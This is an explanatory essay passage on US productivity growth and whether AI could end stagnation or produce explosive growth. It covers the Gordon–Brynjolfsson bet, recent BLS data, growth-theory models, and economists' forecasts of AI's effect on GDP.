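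Gordon has since accepted that the 2010s looked worse than they were. Gordon and Sayed (2024) put productivity growth in the private business sector at 1.1% a year from 2010 to 2019, the slowest decade on record, compared with 2.4% from 1950 to 2009. But firms had laid off unusually many workers in the 2008–2009 recession, which raised output per hour at the time, and rehiring later slowed its growth. They estimate that growth in the 2010s would have been 1.9% without this effect, and conclude that concern about stagnation was overstated.

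That adjustment may be too large. Official figures show growth of 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, a period that includes both the layoffs and the rehiring. Their effects should largely cancel out, so 1.5% is probably a better guide to the underlying trend than either 1.1% or 1.9%, though it is still slow by historical standards.

### The bet on the 2020s

Gordon and Brynjolfsson have bet on whether the slowdown will continue. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in America's private non-farm business sector grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) puts the stake at $400, though Brynjolfsson called it "more of a reputational bet".

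Brynjolfsson is comfortably ahead in the bet. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), productivity grew by 2.1% a year from the last quarter of 2019, just before the bet began, to the second quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, which adds about 0.9% to the level. That brings the total gain to about 15.5%, or nearly 2.2% a year.

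Productivity growth of 1.8% a year for ten years would add up to 19.5%. Productivity has to rise only another 3.5% in the remaining thirteen quarters to reach that, or a little over 1% a year. For Gordon to be right, productivity growth over the rest of the decade would have to be about as slow as it was in the 2010s on his own figures.

Individual quarters and years are a poor guide to the trend. The bureau's March 2026 edition of *Productivity and Costs* shows that productivity rose 2.1% in 2021, fell 1.5% in 2022, and rose 2.0% in 2023 and 3.0% in 2024. Growth in 2025 was 2.1% after revision. The bureau first estimated growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, then cut it to 1.6%. A revision of that size to one quarter changes the level of productivity by only about 0.3%, so Gordon would need many of them to win the bet. The bureau's latest yearly figure, in *Nonfarm business productivity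 up 2.1 percent*, covers the year to the third quarter of 2026 and is close to the average for the decade.

Gordon, the best-known pessimist, has also been too optimistic. Gordon (2010), in *Revisiting U. S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, forecast growth of 2.05% a year in the same sector from 2007 to 2027, but the actual rate up to the third quarter of 2026 was about 1.7%. He overestimated growth in the 2010s and apparently underestimated it for the following decade, after the 2010s had disappointed.

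Winning the bet would not show that a new age of invention had begun. Growth of 2.1% a year equals the average since 1947. It is well below the rate of over 3% that Brookings' *Machines of mind* gives for the period from the Second World War to the early 1970s, and below the nearly 3% of the internet boom. Manufacturing productivity has hardly recovered. It grew 0.1% a year from 2007 to 2019 and has grown 0.5% a year since, against a long-run average of 2.1%. The unusually weak growth of the 2010s has ended, but Gordon's larger claim, that nothing since 1970 has matched the great inventions for long, still stands.

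### Is AI the cause?

Syverson dates the improvement to mid-2022, once the pandemic's distortions had faded. Productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since then, compared with about 1.5% in the 2010s. If this lasted for ten years, output per person would be about 7% higher than at the 2010s rate.

The timing makes it unlikely that generative AI started the improvement. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and spending on AI was still small compared with the economy. Syverson points out that Americans had begun changing jobs and starting businesses more often during the pandemic, which fits the dates better. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the causes mostly predate generative AI and that its effect on total productivity has been small so far. Most firms still use AI lightly or not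 at all, but Carollo and colleagues think large and lasting effects are likely later.

In reply to the argument from timing, Rock suggests in Andrew McAfee's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here* (2026) that the statistics now reflect the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to appear in them. Brynjolfsson similarly argues that firms are moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". The J-curve would predict this, but more job changes and new businesses could also explain the faster productivity growth after 2022, so the dates alone cannot distinguish between the explanations.

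Studies of particular jobs make it plausible that AI is now contributing to productivity growth. Brynjolfsson's research on customer service agents found that a language model raised their productivity by as much as 34%, according to Marketplace. Suppose AI raises output per hour by 20% (an invented figure) wherever people use it. To explain the whole recent improvement of 0.7 points in yearly growth, its use would have to spread to another 3.5% of all working hours each year. Adoption that fast is conceivable in 2026, but not in mid-2022.

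If AI is already important, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Syverson compared the share of firms using AI in each industry in 2025 with the change in that industry's contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25. The two tended to rise together, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, since it improved a lot but used little AI. Leaving it out more than doubles the correlation and makes chance a less likely explanation. But Syverson warns against relying on this, because removing the industry that fits a pattern worst will strengthen the pattern. Even a strong correlation could arise because industries that were already improving quickly were also quicker to buy AI.

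Productivity can also rise without any better technology, if firms run their machines for longer and staff work harder during each recorded hour. John Fernald of the San Francisco Fed publishes a TFP series that tries to remove this effect. The adjustment uses changes in the length of the working week, because firms short of capacity tend to demand longer hours and more effort at the same time. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) calls such adjustments imperfect, but they matter a great deal for a change this small. Gordon and Sayed estimate that layoffs and rehiring alone shifted the average for the 2010s by 0.8 points a year, slightly more than the whole improvement since 2022.

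Syverson says that ordinary TFP shows the same improvement as labour productivity, so extra machinery is not the full explanation. But ordinary TFP also rises when firms use the same people and machines harder, even without technical progress. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output rose by 2.5% while hours worked rose by only 0.2%. Firms could have achieved that with better technology, including AI, or by getting more effort from their existing staff.

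## How strongly does slow past growth count against explosive growth?

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics and computers did not change that rate for long. The strength of this evidence against explosive growth depends on which past cases one counts and on whether AI would remove whatever kept growth slow.

### From a record to a prior

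If something happened in s of n past trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) in the next one. The rule assumes that every possible frequency was equally likely before the first trial. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) describes 150 years of stable growth, or 15 decades, and income per person did not grow by more than 10% a year in any of them. With s = 0 and n = 15, the chance of growth above 10% a year in the next decade is 1/17, or about 6%. The chance of at least one such decade in the next ten is 10/26, or 38%.

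The slowdown since the 1970s doesn't affect this figure, which would still be 1/17 if growth had been 3% in every decade. The rule also gives the same 6% chance to a decade of 30% growth as to a decade of 300% growth, because neither has happened. Nor does the arrival of AI change the result. One could instead count transformative technologies rather than decades. Electricity, industrial chemistry and the computer all failed to raise the growth rate for long, and with no successes in three trials, the rule gives the next technology a 1/5 chance of succeeding.

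The rule would have done badly in 1750. If someone had applied it then to 100 past decades without sustained growth of even 1% a year in income per person, they would have put the chance of such growth in the next decade at 1/102. Industrialisation made such growth normal soon afterwards.

Growth sped up over several thousand years. The number of accelerations alone doesn't make another one look likely, since farming and industry are only two in about 1,000 decades. The better argument for another acceleration, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, is that larger economies grew faster. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. If the growth rate doubles each time the economy doubles, and the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes about 500 and the one after that about 250, so growth becomes explosive within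 2,000 years.

This loop broke around 1900, when richer families began having fewer children and extra output stopped producing extra people. Firms could restore it by spending extra output on AI workers. Tom Davidson made this argument in a 2021 report. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not.

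Growth economists have been much more doubtful. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* reports a talk in which Besiroglu described a survey of these economists, including Gordon. They overwhelmingly expected world growth of about 2% a year for a century, and most gave a 90% range of 1% to 4%. Ten years of growth at 30% followed by 90 years at 2% would average 4.5%, which is above that range. If the economists thought growth was as likely to fall above the range as below it, they gave even one explosive decade no more than about a 5% chance. That is more confidence than the record of past growth alone can justify. Charles Jones, who was surveyed, wrote in 2026 that AI could quite possibly speed up growth.

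Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy debated the question in *The Great Inflection* (2023), assuming that AI could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu gives a 65% chance that growth will run at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, and Clancy gives 10% to 20%. Besiroglu cites the double-digit growth of several East Asian economies as a precedent. The precedent is weak because those countries could copy methods that richer countries had already developed. Clancy replies that growth stayed at 2% over a century in which machines took over work on docks, on assembly lines and in calculation. They agree on the central point, that explosive growth would require automation to become much faster or complete.

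### When ideas get harder to find

Bloom and colleagues' finding that progress takes ever more researchers sounds like a reason to expect slow growth to continue. But the standard model built on it makes growth depend on how fast research effort rises:

g = λn/β

Here g is the long-run growth rate of productivity, n is the growth rate of research effort, λ measures how much added effort speeds up progress, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Rising effort raises the growth rate by λn a year, while each 1% of progress makes further progress β% harder. Growth is steady when these two effects balance.

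Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use λ = 1 and β = 3, based on Bloom and colleagues' estimates.

| Growth in research effort (% a year) | Long-run productivity growth (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 10 |

American research effort has grown by roughly 4% a year since the 1930s. If that growth slowed to 1%, as it might with a shrinking supply of new researchers, stagnation would get worse. If AI could replace researchers and the effective number of researchers grew by 30% a year, productivity growth would eventually reach 10%. So one of the leading explanations of stagnation also implies that growth would accelerate if AI could do the research.

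Cowen observes in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023) that the world has many more potential researchers than it had in the 1960s, yet American growth is lower. The formula also accounts for this, because its long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are.

If n jumped from 4% to 30%, productivity growth would rise gradually, to about 4% after five years and nearly 8% after ten. Even 10% is well short of explosive growth, though output would grow faster than productivity as firms added capital.

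In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth becomes explosive because the economy reinvests its output in more AI. Suppose AI can do all work, and the economy doubles its machines, AI workers and research spending. Output would double even if technology stayed the same. They estimate that doubling research effort also raises productivity by about 25% in the long run, so output would reach 2.5 times its original level. The economy could then fund another, larger expansion, and growth would accelerate even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Scarce land or minerals could weaken this feedback, but in the model the acceleration stops only if they weaken it a lot.

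### Weak links

All of this assumes that AI can do everything that research and production require. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, study what happens if it cannot. Their model treats every task as essential, so the tasks that improve slowly limit total output.

In Clancy's simple version, machines do half of all research tasks instantly, and the researchers they replace move to the other half. Each remaining task has twice as many people working on it, so research goes twice as fast. It does not keep accelerating, because the remaining tasks still depend on people. If machines did 90% of the tasks, research would go ten times as fast. With the values of λ and β above, a lasting tenfold rise in effort would eventually a little more than double productivity, after which growth would slow again.

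Besiroglu thinks this overstates the limit. If AI could do 75% of tasks, a tenfold increase in digital workers might achieve as much as doubling all human labour, and firms can add computer chips much faster than they can add people. The remaining tasks would also become expensive, which would attract investment in automating them. Clancy replies that high wages have always given firms this incentive, yet growth has not accelerated.

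How much a weak link limits output depends on how easily other tasks can make up for it, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below one, no amount of some tasks can fully make up for a lack of others. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI provided an unlimited supply of tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, GDP would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

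| σ | GDP gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | GDP gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones is more pessimistic in his later published article. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation from that article in which GDP rises by only 19% when AI replaces all cognitive labour, worth half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2, but 100% if σ is 0.5. Economists do not know σ well enough to choose between these values with much confidence. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates both below and above one, and the weak links disappear if σ is above one.

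Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, using American data since 1950 to set the pace of automation. Growth accelerates, but output per person is only 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. In one version, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In another, people always have to do 3% of tasks, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year. The two paths look nearly the same for 75 years, so slow growth over the next few decades would be weak evidence about which one we were on.

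Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers in their draft are very preliminary, partly because ChatGPT supplied the estimates of how much work machines had taken over. A larger problem is that their model assumes AI will continue the past pattern of automation. Coey objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that AI may change the parameters they fitted to earlier decades, for instance by helping scientists find and combine existing work. Even within the model, faster progress in machines raises growth considerably. Bayesian Investor notes in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the model's fastest scenario, in which all machines improve as quickly as computer chips have. The blogger expects automation to come sooner than that scenario assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

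Weak links do not depend on either kind of stagnation, and could limit growth even when demand is strong and invention is rapid. They also help explain why vastly cheaper computing has not made people vastly more productive.

### Forecasts for the next decade

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, is near the bottom of that range. He calculates his estimate by multiplying the share of the economy that AI could affect, the share of affected tasks where using AI would be profitable, the average cost saving, and labour's share of the value produced. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his inputs with those used by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel and those in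 the Anthropic working paper by Korinek and colleagues.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy affected | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of that where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.8 in logs (a 55% fall in cost) |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 13.4% in six years |

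The tenfold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's comes from multiplying several smaller disagreements. Acemoglu's estimate does not use past growth rates, so it does not depend on a stagnation thesis. It depends on how much AI can do. Acemoglu made it in 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then, so the 20% figure is probably too low for a ten-year forecast. The formula also has no separate term for AI that speeds up research.

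Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios without giving probabilities. AI raises GDP in 2030 by 1.6%, 8.3% or 32%, and in the extreme case growth reaches 15% a year. (Jones, a co-author, joined Anthropic on 30 June 2026, according to 冷眸 (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of Jones's article.) Fifteen per cent is half the usual threshold for explosive growth, but it is not an upper limit, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and leave out rapid progress in robotics. Research also adds little by 2030 because its benefits build up slowly. In the extreme case, the extra research done by then is enough to raise the stock of ideas by 10% in the long run, but has raised it by only 0.6% by 2030.

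Cowen expects AI to add half a percentage point to annual growth. His main reason, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), is that about half the American economy, including government, higher education and much of health care, is "perpetually sluggish". He also says in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that less productive sectors tend to become a larger share of the economy.

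If productivity grows by 20% a year in half the economy and by 1% in the other half, with σ at 0.5, overall growth starts near 10%. But prices in the faster half fall so quickly that people spend a shrinking share of their income there, and overall growth drops to about 6% after ten years and below 4% after twenty. Cowen's mechanism can therefore stop growth from staying explosive, but it gives a figure as low as half a point only if AI also does little for the faster half. The slower sectors may have contributed to past stagnation, but this argument doesn't depend on the claim in *The Great Stagnation* that America had used up its easy gains.

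In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are exploding but still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast. Growth of 4.7% a year would double income in 15 years, while 30% would multiply it by about 51.

They argue that double-digit growth requires five conditions at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on what AI produces, enough buyers and investment to support production, no economically destructive cyber incidents, and explosive technological progress from automated research. Only a shortage of buyers and investment would resemble secular stagnation. If each condition had an independent 70% chance of holding, there would be a 17% chance of all five holding. But they are not independent, since AI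 that could automate most jobs would probably be good at research too.

Moll has also bet that American GDP per person will not grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against such growth, a break-even probability of 20%.

### How proponents get to 30%

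Explosive growth may not require faster research. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an economy with no technological progress, in which AI can do all work and firms keep buying more of it. If the hardware for one AI worker costs $15,000 and the worker produces as much as an average American, growth exceeds 30% once the economy invests about 20% of its output. This assumes that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. In 2025, Besiroglu cited a price of $50,000 for a chip with roughly the brain's computing power. At that price, the required investment rises to about 46% of output, though cheaper chips would reduce it.

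Weak links need not prevent very fast growth before full automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report simulations from GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI. Simulated growth passes 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when it can do roughly 50% to 70%. When they add obstacles such as cautious investors and workers who cannot change tasks, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks.

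GATE's value for σ is about 0.6, close to the 0.5 that Jones and Tonetti use, so weak links explain little of the difference between the two models. In GATE, AI takes over work much faster and the number of AI workers can grow enormously. Its timing is hard to believe. In the default version, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. That version also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Potlogea and Ho suggest that taxes, regulation or the difficulty of automating physical work might explain why investors spent so much less, but they do not know which matters most.
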